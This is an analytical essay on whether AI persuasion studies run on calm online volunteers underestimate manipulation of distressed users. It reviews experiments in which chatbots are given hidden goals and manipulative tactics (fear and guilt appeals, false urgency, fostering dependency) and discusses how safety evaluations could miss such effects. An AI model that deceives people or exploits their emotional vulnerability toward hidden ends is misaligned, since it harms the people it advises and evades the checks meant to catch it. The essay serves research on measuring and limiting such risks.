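# Do calm laboratory studies underestimate AI manipulation in emotionally charged settings?

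## What persuasion tests measure and why participants' emotional state matters

An AI persuasion test is an experiment that measures how far an AI system can change what people believe or do. AI companies use these tests to judge the risks of their models, and academic researchers use them to learn how large the effect is and what drives it. The participants are mostly paid volunteers who sign up through an online platform and talk with a chatbot for a few minutes. Outside the laboratory, people also talk to chatbots after a bereavement, during a quarrel, or after receiving a final demand for payment. One hypothesis is that strong emotion makes people easier to sway, in which case tests on calm volunteers would underestimate the effect on these users. Laboratory tests can also overestimate persuasion, because they hold volunteers' attention in a way that ordinary life does not.

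### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning, for example through deception or pressure. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction for AI systems in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. In their account, rationally persuasive AI relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulative AI exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information.

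Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts their accounts roughly into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with some ordinary case. An account built on hidden influence leaves out nagging, which is obvious to the person being nagged, and emotional blackmail need not involve any trick. Several of the everyday tactics in the entry work through emotion, such as making someone feel guilty or heightening a fear. But an emotional appeal can be fair. Graphic pictures of what smoking does are not obviously manipulative, even if the viewer learns nothing new from them. This complicates testing, because a chatbot that tells a frightened person a frightening truth may be persuading honestly.

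Persuasion tests measure two things. Persuasive efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after the interaction, compared with a control group. Researchers might ask participants to rate a policy from 0 to 100, randomly assign them to talk with the model or read a neutral text, and then ask them to rate it again. If the first group moves 8 points toward the model's position and the control group moves 3, the efficacy is 5 points. Manipulative propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work, measured by counting those tactics in the transcripts. In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues found that a high count does not necessarily mean a large effect.

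Susceptibility is how likely a given person in a given state is to be moved by a persuasion attempt. Questionnaires tend to measure only the part that stays stable over time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated their agreement with 30 general statements about themselves after their conversations, using items from a scale of susceptibility to persuasion. Such a score can distinguish gullible people from wary ones, but it cannot show whether the same person is easier to sway an hour after a car crash.

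### Kinds of emotional state

A hot state is one of strong emotion or bodily drive, such as terror, rage, lust or exhaustion, and a cold state is a calm one. People in one state tend to mispredict how they would feel or act in the other, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* extended this idea to how people explain past behaviour.

"Hot" is a coarse label. Psychologists often describe feelings by their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and their arousal (how activated they are). *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* gives an example of each combination: excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, contentment is pleasant and low in arousal, anxiety is unpleasant and high in arousal, and sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal. A mourner's sadness and a new lover's excitement therefore differ in both valence and arousal,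 and we have no good reason to assume that they change susceptibility by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

Emotions also differ in where they come from. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) describes someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker holds out a photograph of a starving seven-year-old. Both the pleasure of the afternoon and the feeling about the child can affect the donation. The pleasure is incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated to the decision. The feeling about the child is integral emotion, which is caused by the decision or message itself.

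A chatbot user's emotion is likewise incidental if they ask about pension funds while still shaking from a row with a neighbour, and integral if they ask about treatments while terrified by a biopsy result. The difference may matter a good deal, because people tend to discount a feeling once they notice that its source is irrelevant, and strong emotions usually have an obvious source. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that an intense incidental emotion may sway an unrelated judgement less than a vague mood does, although the outlook that comes with a particular emotion could still have an effect after people discount the feeling. So a researcher who angers participants with a film clip and finds no effect on their views about pensions has learned little about people who are angry about their pensions.

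Ecological validity is how closely the conditions of a study resemble those to which its results are applied. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, a work on acoustics, breaks it into three elements: representative participants, representative conditions, and a task that engages the same thinking as the everyday activity. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) distrust the term because the psychologist Egon Brunswik coined it for the correlation between a sensory cue and the object behind it, and researchers now use it loosely to dismiss experiments they dislike. They advise naming the exact context of interest. The question "Do calm studies generalise to the real world?" is too vague to answer, but a researcher could test whether an effect measured among paid volunteers discussing tax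 policy also holds for people choosing a clinic in the week of a cancer diagnosis.

### The argument in four premises

The case that calm studies underestimate AI manipulation needs four things to be true:

1. The people who take part in persuasion tests are mostly calm.
2. Many of the people whom AI could harm are not.
3. Strong emotion raises susceptibility.
4. No other difference between study and life cancels the effect of emotion.

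Researchers could check whether participants are calm by using mood ratings or bodily measurements at the start of a session. Recruitment records are a poor substitute. The persuasion studies tabulated in *AutoSynthesis* (2026) recruited mostly through online platforms such as Prolific, Amazon Mechanical Turk and CloudResearch, and a worker on these platforms may be stressed about overdue rent. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants each argued with a chatbot four times in a virtual-reality headset and reported valence and arousal after each conversation. The study treated these ratings as an outcome of the conversation, not as a starting state that might change its effect. It is reasonable to guess that most volunteers are calm, but this is mostly unconfirmed.

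The relevant evidence about users at risk is a record of their feelings in daily life. *Relationship Between Valence and Arousal for Subjective Experience in a Real-life Setting* collected such records from residents of supportive housing through ecological momentary assessment, in which people repeatedly report their state as they go about their day. The same method could show what share of chatbot users are in an emotionally charged state when they open a conversation. Chat logs would be weaker evidence because a person can write calmly about a divorce.

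Testing whether strong emotion makes people easier to persuade requires experiments that vary both emotion and persuasion. Researchers look for an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of persuasion differs with emotional state. This takes at least four groups: calm and emotional participants, each with and without the persuasion. Suppose frightened participants like an insurance policy 12 points more after talking to a chatbot. If frightened participants who read a neutral text like it 9 points more, the chatbot contributed only 3 points and the rest came from fear. Emotion does not necessarily weaken judgement. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 35 years of research and described emotions as "sometimes harmful and sometimes beneficial" drivers of decisions. A frightened person may accept the first offer of help, or may distrust every offer.

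Field experiments are the most direct way to test whether something else cancels the effect. Volunteers are paid to read to the end, whereas people at home can close the tab. Volunteers also know they are being studied and seldom call a friend for advice. They have little to lose, and a person whose own savings are at risk may think harder. Researchers have rarely considered the role of stakes. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with AI help, found that only 12 of 97 papers discussed how incentives might have affected their results. One of the 12 reported that the amount at stake made no difference to laypeople's trust in a model, but its experiment covered only a limited range of amounts.

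### From the study to the setting

A short formula connects the premises. The average effect of persuasion in a setting is the sum, over emotional states, of the share of people in each state times the effect in that state:

average effect = Σ (share of people in the state × effect in that state)

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) apply the same formula to age instead of emotion. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older, so a researcher who wants the overall effect there multiplies each group's effect by its share of New York's population and adds up the results. Statisticians call age an effect modifier here because the size of the effect depends on it. In these terms, the third premise is that emotional state is an effect modifier for persuasion, and that heightened emotion increases the effect.

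Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a conversation with a chatbot moves calm people by 5 points and people in a hot state by 12. In a study where 10% of participants are in a hot state, researchers would measure an average effect of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 12 = 5.7 points. In a setting where 60% of users are in a hot state, the average effect would be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 12 = 9.2 points.

The 3.5-point gap is the difference between the setting and the study in the share of people in a hot emotional state (0.5), multiplied by the difference in effect between hot and calm people (7 points). If either difference is zero, there is no gap. If people in a hot state are harder to persuade, with an effect of 3 points instead of 12, the effect would be 4.8 points in the study and 3.8 in the setting, so the study would overestimate it.

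If inattention halves every effect outside the study, the average effect in the setting falls from 9.2 to 4.6 points, below the study's 5.7, even though emotion still more than doubles the effect on each person. With these numbers, the study underestimates the effect in the setting only if more than about 62% of the laboratory effect persists in ordinary life. Inattention may not affect everyone equally. If it halves the effect on calm users but frightened users remain fully attentive, the average in the setting is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.2 points.

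Reweighting a calm study in this way requires that some participants were in a hot state. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this condition as positivity, meaning that every relevant subgroup must have some chance of inclusion. If everyone in the study was calm, it provides no hot-state estimate to put into the formula. If 10% of a 1,000-person study were in a hot state, the margin of error for the effect on those 100 people would still be three times as wide as for the 900 calm ones, other things equal.

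The researcher also needs to know what share of people in the setting are emotionally aroused, which usually nobody has measured. Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) address this kind of gap in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*. The basic remedy is to try a range of plausible values for the share. In the invented example, each increase of ten percentage points in the share of emotionally aroused users adds 0.7 points to the average.

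The hardest condition to check is that the effect within each emotional state is the same in the study and in the real setting. Pearl and Bareinboim show that this condition can fail when the measured trait is a proxy for another. For example, if language skill is a proxy for age, and New Yorkers acquire that skill younger than people in another city, then people with equal skill in the two cities differ in age and may respond differently. The label "distressed" could mislead in the same way, because it might mean mild worry among study volunteers and recent bereavement among users.

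Reweighting also goes wrong if the treatment changes the trait, and a chatbot can frighten or soothe people. Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping people by their emotional state before the conversation, so that any emotion the chatbot causes counts as part of its effect.

How much a chatbot sways someone in an emotional state depends on the chatbot's behavior as well as the person's susceptibility. In some conversations, Wei and colleagues gave the chatbot heart-rate and pupil data, along with instructions to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone. Participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of these conversations, compared with 26% of the others. The study had only 24 participants, and the data and instructions changed together, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference. But a chatbot that adapts to its user will treat a frightened person differently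 from a calm one, so a test on calm people may never elicit the behavior that matters in emotionally charged settings.

### Wrong averages and wrong rankings

The examples so far show that a calm study can misestimate a model's average effect. That error matters most to someone deciding whether the effect is small enough to tolerate. A calm study can also rank two models incorrectly. The effects below are again invented and are measured in points.

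| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on calm people | 6 | 4 |
| Effect on people in a hot state | 7 | 12 |
| Average in a study with 10% hot | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Average in a setting with 60% hot | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Same setting, every effect halved | 3.3 | 4.4 |

A company that relied on the study would release Model B as the less persuasive of the two. But Model B is the more persuasive one in the setting, and would be wherever more than about 29% of users were in a hot state. If every effect were halved, Model B would still be the more persuasive, but its average would be 4.4, close to the study's 4.8. A study can therefore get a model's average roughly right and still rank the models incorrectly. If strong emotion instead doubled every model's effect, the study's ranking would be right but its averages would be too low.

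Researchers often trust their comparisons between conditions more than their averages. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested AI-written phishing emails with four levels of personal detail, and every participant rated messages from all four levels in a survey that disclosed its purpose. According to the paper, this design is suited to comparing the levels but cannot estimate how many people would click in real life. That distinction is sensible, but the comparison applies to real inboxes only if the four levels keep the same order there. An employee panicking about a deadline might click on anything marked urgent, whatever personal detail it contains.

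Tests on calm participants can also produce the wrong ranking of tactics, which could misdirect safety work. Appeals to fear were associated with less belief change among the online volunteers whom Akbulut and colleagues tested. A developer might conclude that such appeals backfire and concentrate on suppressing the tactics that worked. If the same appeals succeed with people who are already afraid, the developer will have neglected the tactic most dangerous to those people.

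## Experiments on AI persuasion with calm participants

The finding about fear appeals comes from nine experiments that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on investing and one on health. All nine used Gemini 3 Pro as the persuader.

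### Chatbot conversations compared with information cards

Each participant rated a view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned about the topic, and rated the view again. About a third learned by turning over cards on a screen. The others chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as talking the participant out of supporting a policy. For half the chatbot group, they also instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics, which they call explicit steering. For the other half, which they call non-explicit steering, they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

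In the policy experiments, people considered a national issue such as farm subsidies in India. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, which was $3 in the United States, to a civic organisation. In the finance experiments, they split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a $1 bonus on their final split. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers invented the organisations, funds and supplements.

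The cards also argued for one side, so the experiments measured how much more a conversation persuades than one-sided reading does. The effect of a conversation compared with learning nothing is probably larger.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who do not. Among investors who talked to the explicitly steered chatbot and whose first choice of fund went against its goal, 327 switched funds and 175 did not, giving odds of 1.87. Among those who read the cards instead, 153 switched and 282 did not, giving odds of 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards. The odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the percentages who switched, which were 65% with the chatbot and 35% with the cards, or about 1.9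 times as many.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money committed | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Each cell gives the number for explicit steering first, then the number for non-explicit steering. An asterisk marks a 95% confidence interval that excludes 1. "Strengthened" means that someone who was neutral or already on the model's side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and "flipped" means that someone crossed the midpoint to the model's side. The commitment in principle was signing the petition or asking to speak to an adviser.

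The conversations changed people's beliefs more than what they did with their money. In the policy experiments, 15% of people donated after talking to the explicitly steered model and 12% after reading the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. Investors staked their bonus more often after a conversation (62% against 52%), but they were betting on whatever split they had ended up with, so the conversation may only have made them more confident in it. People are usually harmed through something they do, and these experiments found at most modest effects on actions.

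The low figure in the health column doesn't show that people resist persuasion on subjects that worry them, because a choice between two digestion supplements is unlikely to frighten anyone. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, as they were written to look like reviews from a focus group, and this made it hard for the chatbot to do better. Participants found the non-explicitly steered model repetitive in the health experiments and rated its knowledge 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.32 in the policy experiments. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety guardrails on health topics made the model stick closely to its instructions.

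Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the two Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference. In the health and policy experiments, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than Western ones but committed to action more often. This variation makes it more plausible that results also depend on participants' emotional state, but it doesn't show whether strong emotion would make AI manipulation more or less effective.

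The experiments neither induced nor measured an emotional state. The surveys at the end covered AI literacy, attitudes to AI, financial risk-taking, financial literacy and health-consciousness, but not mood. The results therefore average any distressed participants together with calm ones.

### Manipulative tactics and belief change

Akbulut and colleagues also used a second language model to count eight types of manipulative tactics, which they call cues, in transcripts from the policy experiments only. The cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

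That gap made little difference to the outcomes. In the policy experiments, 49% of people flipped their belief with the explicitly steered model and 46% with the other model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all three domains, the two kinds of steering differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons. These results are the basis for the conclusion that using many tactics does not necessarily have a large effect.

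Two of the three exceptions are in the health experiments, where 55% of participants flipped under explicit steering and 41% under non-explicit steering. Nobody counted cues in those experiments. The tactics may have worked, or the fuller instructions may just have produced a better conversation, since participants also rated the explicitly steered health model as more knowledgeable. The conclusion that tactics add little is therefore safest for chats about national policy, where it was tested.

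The correlations with individual tactics are even weaker evidence. Participants' beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they ran. Eight tactics and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and one or two of 32 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

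The count of tactics is also noisy. The judging model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on borderline ones. When experts labelled some of the borderline examples, their agreement with the model was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even a solid correlation would not establish the cause, because a model may appeal to fear because someone is resisting. Suppose that 500 open-minded people and 500 stubborn people talk to a model, and that an appeal to fear makes anyone 10 percentage points more likely to change sides. Without the appeal, 60% of the open-minded and 20% of the stubborn would change. The model tries fear on 100 of the open-minded people and, because they keep objecting, on 300 of the stubborn ones. Of the 400 people who receive the appeal, 160 (40%) change sides, compared with 280 (47%) of the other 600. In this invented example, the people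 who receive the appeal change sides less often, even though it makes each of them more likely to do so.

One result fits this explanation. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, some of whom were instructed to resist, the share of responses with a manipulative cue rose to 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. The model's tactics evidently depend on whom it is talking to. But if the model used every tactic more when it met resistance, attacks on out-groups and attempts to sow doubt should also have been associated with less belief change, and they were associated with more. The explanation works only if the model responds to resistance with appeals to fear and guilt in particular.

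Would the negative correlation hold for frightened people? I see no way to tell from these data, and—

because nobody asked participants how they felt—no reanalysis could settle it. The study defines an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates a danger or makes one up. A calm person chatting about farm subsidies may notice the exaggeration and trust the chatbot less. A farmer who already lies awake over the subsidy may hear only confirmation, or may want reassurance and stop listening. There is also no induction check, so it is unclear whether the fear appeals frightened anyone in the first place.

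Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that an online study is far removed from real settings and that theirs involved no real-world harm, since deliberately harming participants would be indefensible. They say that mental health, companionship and romance may need their own tests, and leave the exploitation of vulnerable people to future work. Their design also guaranteed the model five exchanges on its chosen subject, which would not be guaranteed in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use had about a tenth as much effect on opinions as one arranged conversation.

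### Hidden objectives in personal advice

Two other experiments come closer to emotionally charged situations because their participants asked for advice on personal matters. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to financial scenarios, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as resolving a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a nonexistent product, and the harmful responses to emotional trouble were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

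Participants discussed the scenario with one of three chatbots: a neutral one that tried to help, a manipulative one with a hidden objective, or one with both a hidden objective and a set of established psychological strategies. In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. Adding the strategies did not raise these rates, much as explicit steering added little in the DeepMind policy experiments.

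The abstract gives different financial figures (62.3% and 35.8%) from the results section (61.4% and 28.3%). The results section is probably right, because its percentages match the effect size it reports, a Cohen's h (a standardised difference between two percentages) of 0.68. The abstract's percentages would give about 0.54.

In the study by Sabour and colleagues, the manipulative chatbot raised the rate of harmful switches above the neutral chatbot's by 33 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 30 in the emotional ones, and Cohen's h was 0.68 in both. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were less susceptible in the emotional scenarios, perhaps because they rely on intuition there and distrust an algorithm's advice. This would count against the idea that emotion makes people easier to manipulate, but the comparison behind it does not support it well. It pools all three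 chatbots, including the neutral one, and people made fewer harmful switches in the emotional scenarios even when nobody was manipulating them.

More importantly, the researchers asked participants to imagine a conflict, and someone who imagines a quarrel with a friend may remain calm. To protect participants, the researchers also screened out anyone whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This was right, but it excluded some of the people it is most important to study for this question.

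In the experiment's financial scenarios, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches. In the emotional scenarios, Sabour and colleagues suggest that emotionally reactive people were more susceptible, but the association was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.08). Self-esteem and emotional reactivity are lasting traits. The experiment did not induce temporary states or test whether such states changed the result.

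In their comments, 28.9% of participants who faced the strategy-equipped chatbot in the financial scenarios mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted, compared with 9.7% in the emotional scenarios. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 39 people, but the difference deserves a follow-up. People may be less on guard against a hidden agenda when discussing their relationships than when discussing their money.

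In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 participants recruited in the United States and Britain through Prolific chose a question from a list that ranged from whether to start investing to what to do about feeling lonely. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100, talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges, and rated the belief again. Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive. A chatbot with a harmful incentive might try to make a lonely person dependent on it, while one with a prosocial incentive would encourage independence.

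In the first version of the paper, chatbots with a hidden incentive moved beliefs by 5.83 points on average, compared with 1.44 for those without one. Chatbots with a harmful incentive moved beliefs significantly more than those with a prosocial one. Giving the chatbot a profile of the person, including demographics and personality, made no significant difference.

Individual changes varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation was about 22 points and the median change was close to zero, so many people hardly moved while a few moved a long way. It would be useful to know who those few were. They may have included someone who chose the loneliness question because they were lonely, or someone who picked it at random. Shen and colleagues collected demographics, values and personality traits, but they don't report comparisons based on how people felt at the start.

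They also tested whether language models could predict belief change from the transcript. Predictions correlated with the real changes at roughly 0.4, and adding the person's demographics and personality hardly helped. Several existing methods for detecting manipulative language correlated poorly with belief change. Much of the variation in belief change therefore seems to come from something other than the chatbot's wording or the person's stable traits. Emotional state could explain some of it, but so could random noise in how people use a slider.

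Shen and colleagues avoided extreme or high-stakes topics and say that their data may therefore underestimate manipulation where more is at stake, such as in a crisis. This is close to the hypothesis that calm studies underestimate manipulation, but they offer it as a limitation and did not test it, since their experiment had no high-stakes group.

### Facts and urgency

If people are persuaded mainly by information, their emotional state might matter less than it seems, or it might matter by changing how they use the information. The main evidence on this point is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). According to Akbulut and colleagues, its large experiments found that the richness of a model's factual content contributed most to its persuasiveness. Personalisation had only small effects, and model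 size was not a main factor either. Lin and colleagues (2025) reported similar results from experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared features of the model and its messages, but did not vary participants' emotional state. Their result describes people who have the time and patience to read a fact-filled argument. It is an open question whether facts would still be the most persuasive approach with someone who is panicking. Such a person might skip the evidence and respond to a confident tone, or might be desperate for information and read every word.

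*When LLMs Manipulate*, an October 2026 study by Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, did include emotional messages. Each of the 120 participants did twelve tasks in which an AI system made a suggestion. Some suggestions invoked expert authority, some cited what most people do, some appealed to the common good, and some used "emotional urgency", meaning scarcity, fear or time pressure. On a vulnerability index from 0 to 1, authority scored 0.58, emotional urgency 0.53, and the neutral suggestions used as a control 0.22.

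The apparent success of fear and pressure here does not clearly contradict the DeepMind correlation, because the index combines compliance, trust and emotional reactivity. A frightening message that upsets people raises the score even if nobody follows the suggestion, so part of the effect of emotional urgency may come from how the index is defined. Without separate compliance figures for each kind of message, we cannot tell how much more often people did what the system suggested.

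The emotion measure is also indirect. Asif and colleagues inferred how participants felt from the wording of reflections they wrote after each interaction. This could detect distress caused by the message, but it cannot show whether someone was distressed beforehand, which a test of susceptibility must measure.

The statistics call for caution as well. The paper gives the correlation between the intensity of the manipulation and the vulnerability index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. The test comparing the kinds of message comes with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.41, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.19. The sample of 120 was small and came from academic mailing lists and online professional communities, with an average age of 28.6. I would treat the study as a reason to run a better one—

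one that reports compliance separately and records how people feel before the message arrives.

The table shows how each study handled emotion. The virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues recorded feelings more directly than the others in the table.

| Study | Participants | Emotion in the material | Participants' own emotional state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | Fear and guilt appeals, counted in policy chats | Neither measured nor induced |
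| Sabour and colleagues | 233 | Imagined conflicts and similar troubles | Not induced; people at risk of distress screened out |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,035 | Some questions about loneliness and relationships | Ignored in the reported comparisons |
| Asif and colleagues | 120 | Messages using fear, scarcity or time pressure | Inferred afterwards from written reflections |
| Wei and colleagues | 24 | Chatbot told to adapt to the person's inferred state | Measured after each conversation, not induced |

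Wei and colleagues came closest to putting people under pressure, perhaps unintentionally. Participants had 50 seconds to answer each message while a red light flashed. This rule was meant to keep them engaged and draw out genuine reactions, and it may also have raised their arousal. But it applied to every conversation, so the experiment had no relaxed group for comparison.

### How the results enter safety decisions

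DeepMind uses its human experiments as the foundation for testing its own models for harmful manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "critical capability level" for this risk, which the company added to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks from advanced models. The level is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are in its model card, the document that accompanies a release.

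If distressed users are much easier to sway than crowd workers, a model could stay below this level in testing and exceed it in use. The company could also restrict a model that would have done little harm, if persuasion is stronger in the laboratory because people are more attentive there. King calls the method a way to measure manipulation "in the real world" but also notes, more carefully, that behaviour in a controlled laboratory setting does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. King adds that DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, in which people "might be more susceptible to influence".

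Akbulut and colleagues cite public documents from other developers that also address the subject: Meta's model card for Llama 3, a 2024 Anthropic study of how persuasive its models are, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The Anthropic study measured persuasion, but the Model Spec does not measure how susceptible people are to it.

European rules put more weight on outcomes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues read the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the Act, as also defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Persuasion experiments are difficult to use as evidence of significant harm because an ethical experiment cannot cause any. A developer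 has to infer from a supplement trial or a $1 stake whether an AI could lead someone to lose their pension, and that person may be in a very different state of mind from the participants.

Akbulut and colleagues respond partly by counting tactics as well as outcomes. They argue that trying to bypass someone's reasoning is harmful even if the attempt fails, and that developers can observe a model's behaviour before release. Counting tactics makes the assessment depend less on how susceptible the volunteers are, but the volunteers still influence the results because the model adapts to what they write.

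The same problem affects remedies. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain in the week before the AI Act's Article 50 transparency rules took effect. The chatbot used the most effective persuasion prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues. One group saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and another saw a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its persuasive goal. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. The experiment also compared anger between conditions and found no significant difference, but it did not vary how participants felt on arrival. The result therefore doesn't show whether such a card would protect a person who is too upset to read it properly, which a regulator relying on it would need to know.

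## Theories of how strong emotion changes the response to persuasion

The chatbot experiments did not vary how participants felt, so predictions about frightened or angry users have to come from theory. Some psychological theories predict that strong emotion makes people easier to persuade. Others predict that it can make them easier or harder to persuade, depending on which emotion it is, what the person is already attending to, or how hard the persuader pushes.

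An invented example helps to compare the theories. A saver reads a rumour that their bank is about to fail and asks a chatbot for advice. The chatbot has a hidden goal of sending customers to a particular investment firm. It warns that the money could be gone by morning and urges the saver to move everything tonight into an account at that firm. Further down, it mentions that the account has no deposit insurance. Is a panicked saver more likely to agree than a calm one?

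### Relief and narrowed attention

*Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) gives an influential reason to think that calm studies underestimate manipulation in emotionally charged settings. It groups emotions with hunger, pain, craving and sexual desire as "visceral factors", which feel good or, more often, bad in themselves and change how much a person wants particular things. As these states intensify, attention narrows to whatever would relieve them, to the present, and to oneself.

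Loewenstein expects the focus on the present to apply only to things that would satisfy the feeling. He predicts that a hungry person will be short-sighted about food, but will choose between money now and money later much as anyone else would, provided the money can't buy food. By the same logic, panic about a bank should make the saver impatient for safety but not impulsive about everything.

Loewenstein also states this mathematically. Let v(x, α, t) be the value that a person's behaviour places on option x when the visceral state has intensity α and the option is t days away. Take an immediate option x and a delayed option y that are equally attractive at intensity α. At any higher intensity α′, the immediate one wins:

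if v(x, α, 0) = v(y, α, t), then v(x, α′, 0) > v(y, α′, t)

Suppose the saver is moderately worried and torn between moving the money tonight and phoning the bank in the morning. If the worry grows, moving the money tonight becomes the more attractive option, even though neither has changed. Loewenstein observes that con artists and high-pressure salespeople insist on immediate action, presumably because they know such feelings subside.

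Loewenstein doesn't expect the effect to keep growing as emotion intensifies. People handle mild fear sensibly, but extreme fear can immobilise them, and a saver frozen with terror may transfer no money. An experiment that compared only calm and terrified people could therefore miss a peak in between. Loewenstein calls his claims "propositions" to emphasise that they are tentative. Much of his evidence concerns appetites, pain and addiction, and he discusses persuasion mainly through examples such as the con artist.

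In *Consumer vulnerability to scams, swindles, and fraud*, Langenderfer and Shimp (2001) drew on a survey of expert opinion to apply the idea to scams. They too called their theory tentative. The Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009), a report by psychologists at the University of Exeter, explains the mechanism. A scam message arouses a strong want or fear, or acts on one the person already has. The person then concentrates on the promised reward and becomes less likely to notice signs of deception. Someone with severe arthritis may fix on the word "cure" and overlook everything suspicious about the seller. The panicked saver concentrates on safety and overlooks the line about deposit insurance. Langenderfer and Shimp expected the strength of the effect to vary with self-control, gullibility and knowledge of scams, among other things.

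Scam victims in the Exeter team's own research reported putting more mental effort into analysing the offers than non-victims did, which fits this account awkwardly. The team suggests that victims had been drawn in, whereas many non-victims threw the letters away after a glance. The theory could still be right, because someone can think for hours about a reward and never examine the seller. Researchers testing it should therefore measure what people think about as well as how much they think.

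### Scrutiny, cues and biased thinking

Dual-process theories of persuasion distinguish examining a message carefully from relying on shortcuts, such as trusting a source that looks official. In the elaboration likelihood model, which *Mental States* summarises, people examine a message carefully only if they have both the motivation and the ability. The heuristic-systematic model adds a threshold, which is the level of confidence a person wants. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* explains that people who can't reach it through shortcuts are likely to start examining the content.

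Emotion could make people scrutinize a message less or more. Panic and a deadline reduce the saver's ability to read carefully, so they might skip the line about insurance. But the saver also has a great deal to lose, which may make them more motivated to read and want more confidence before acting, so they might reread that line several times.

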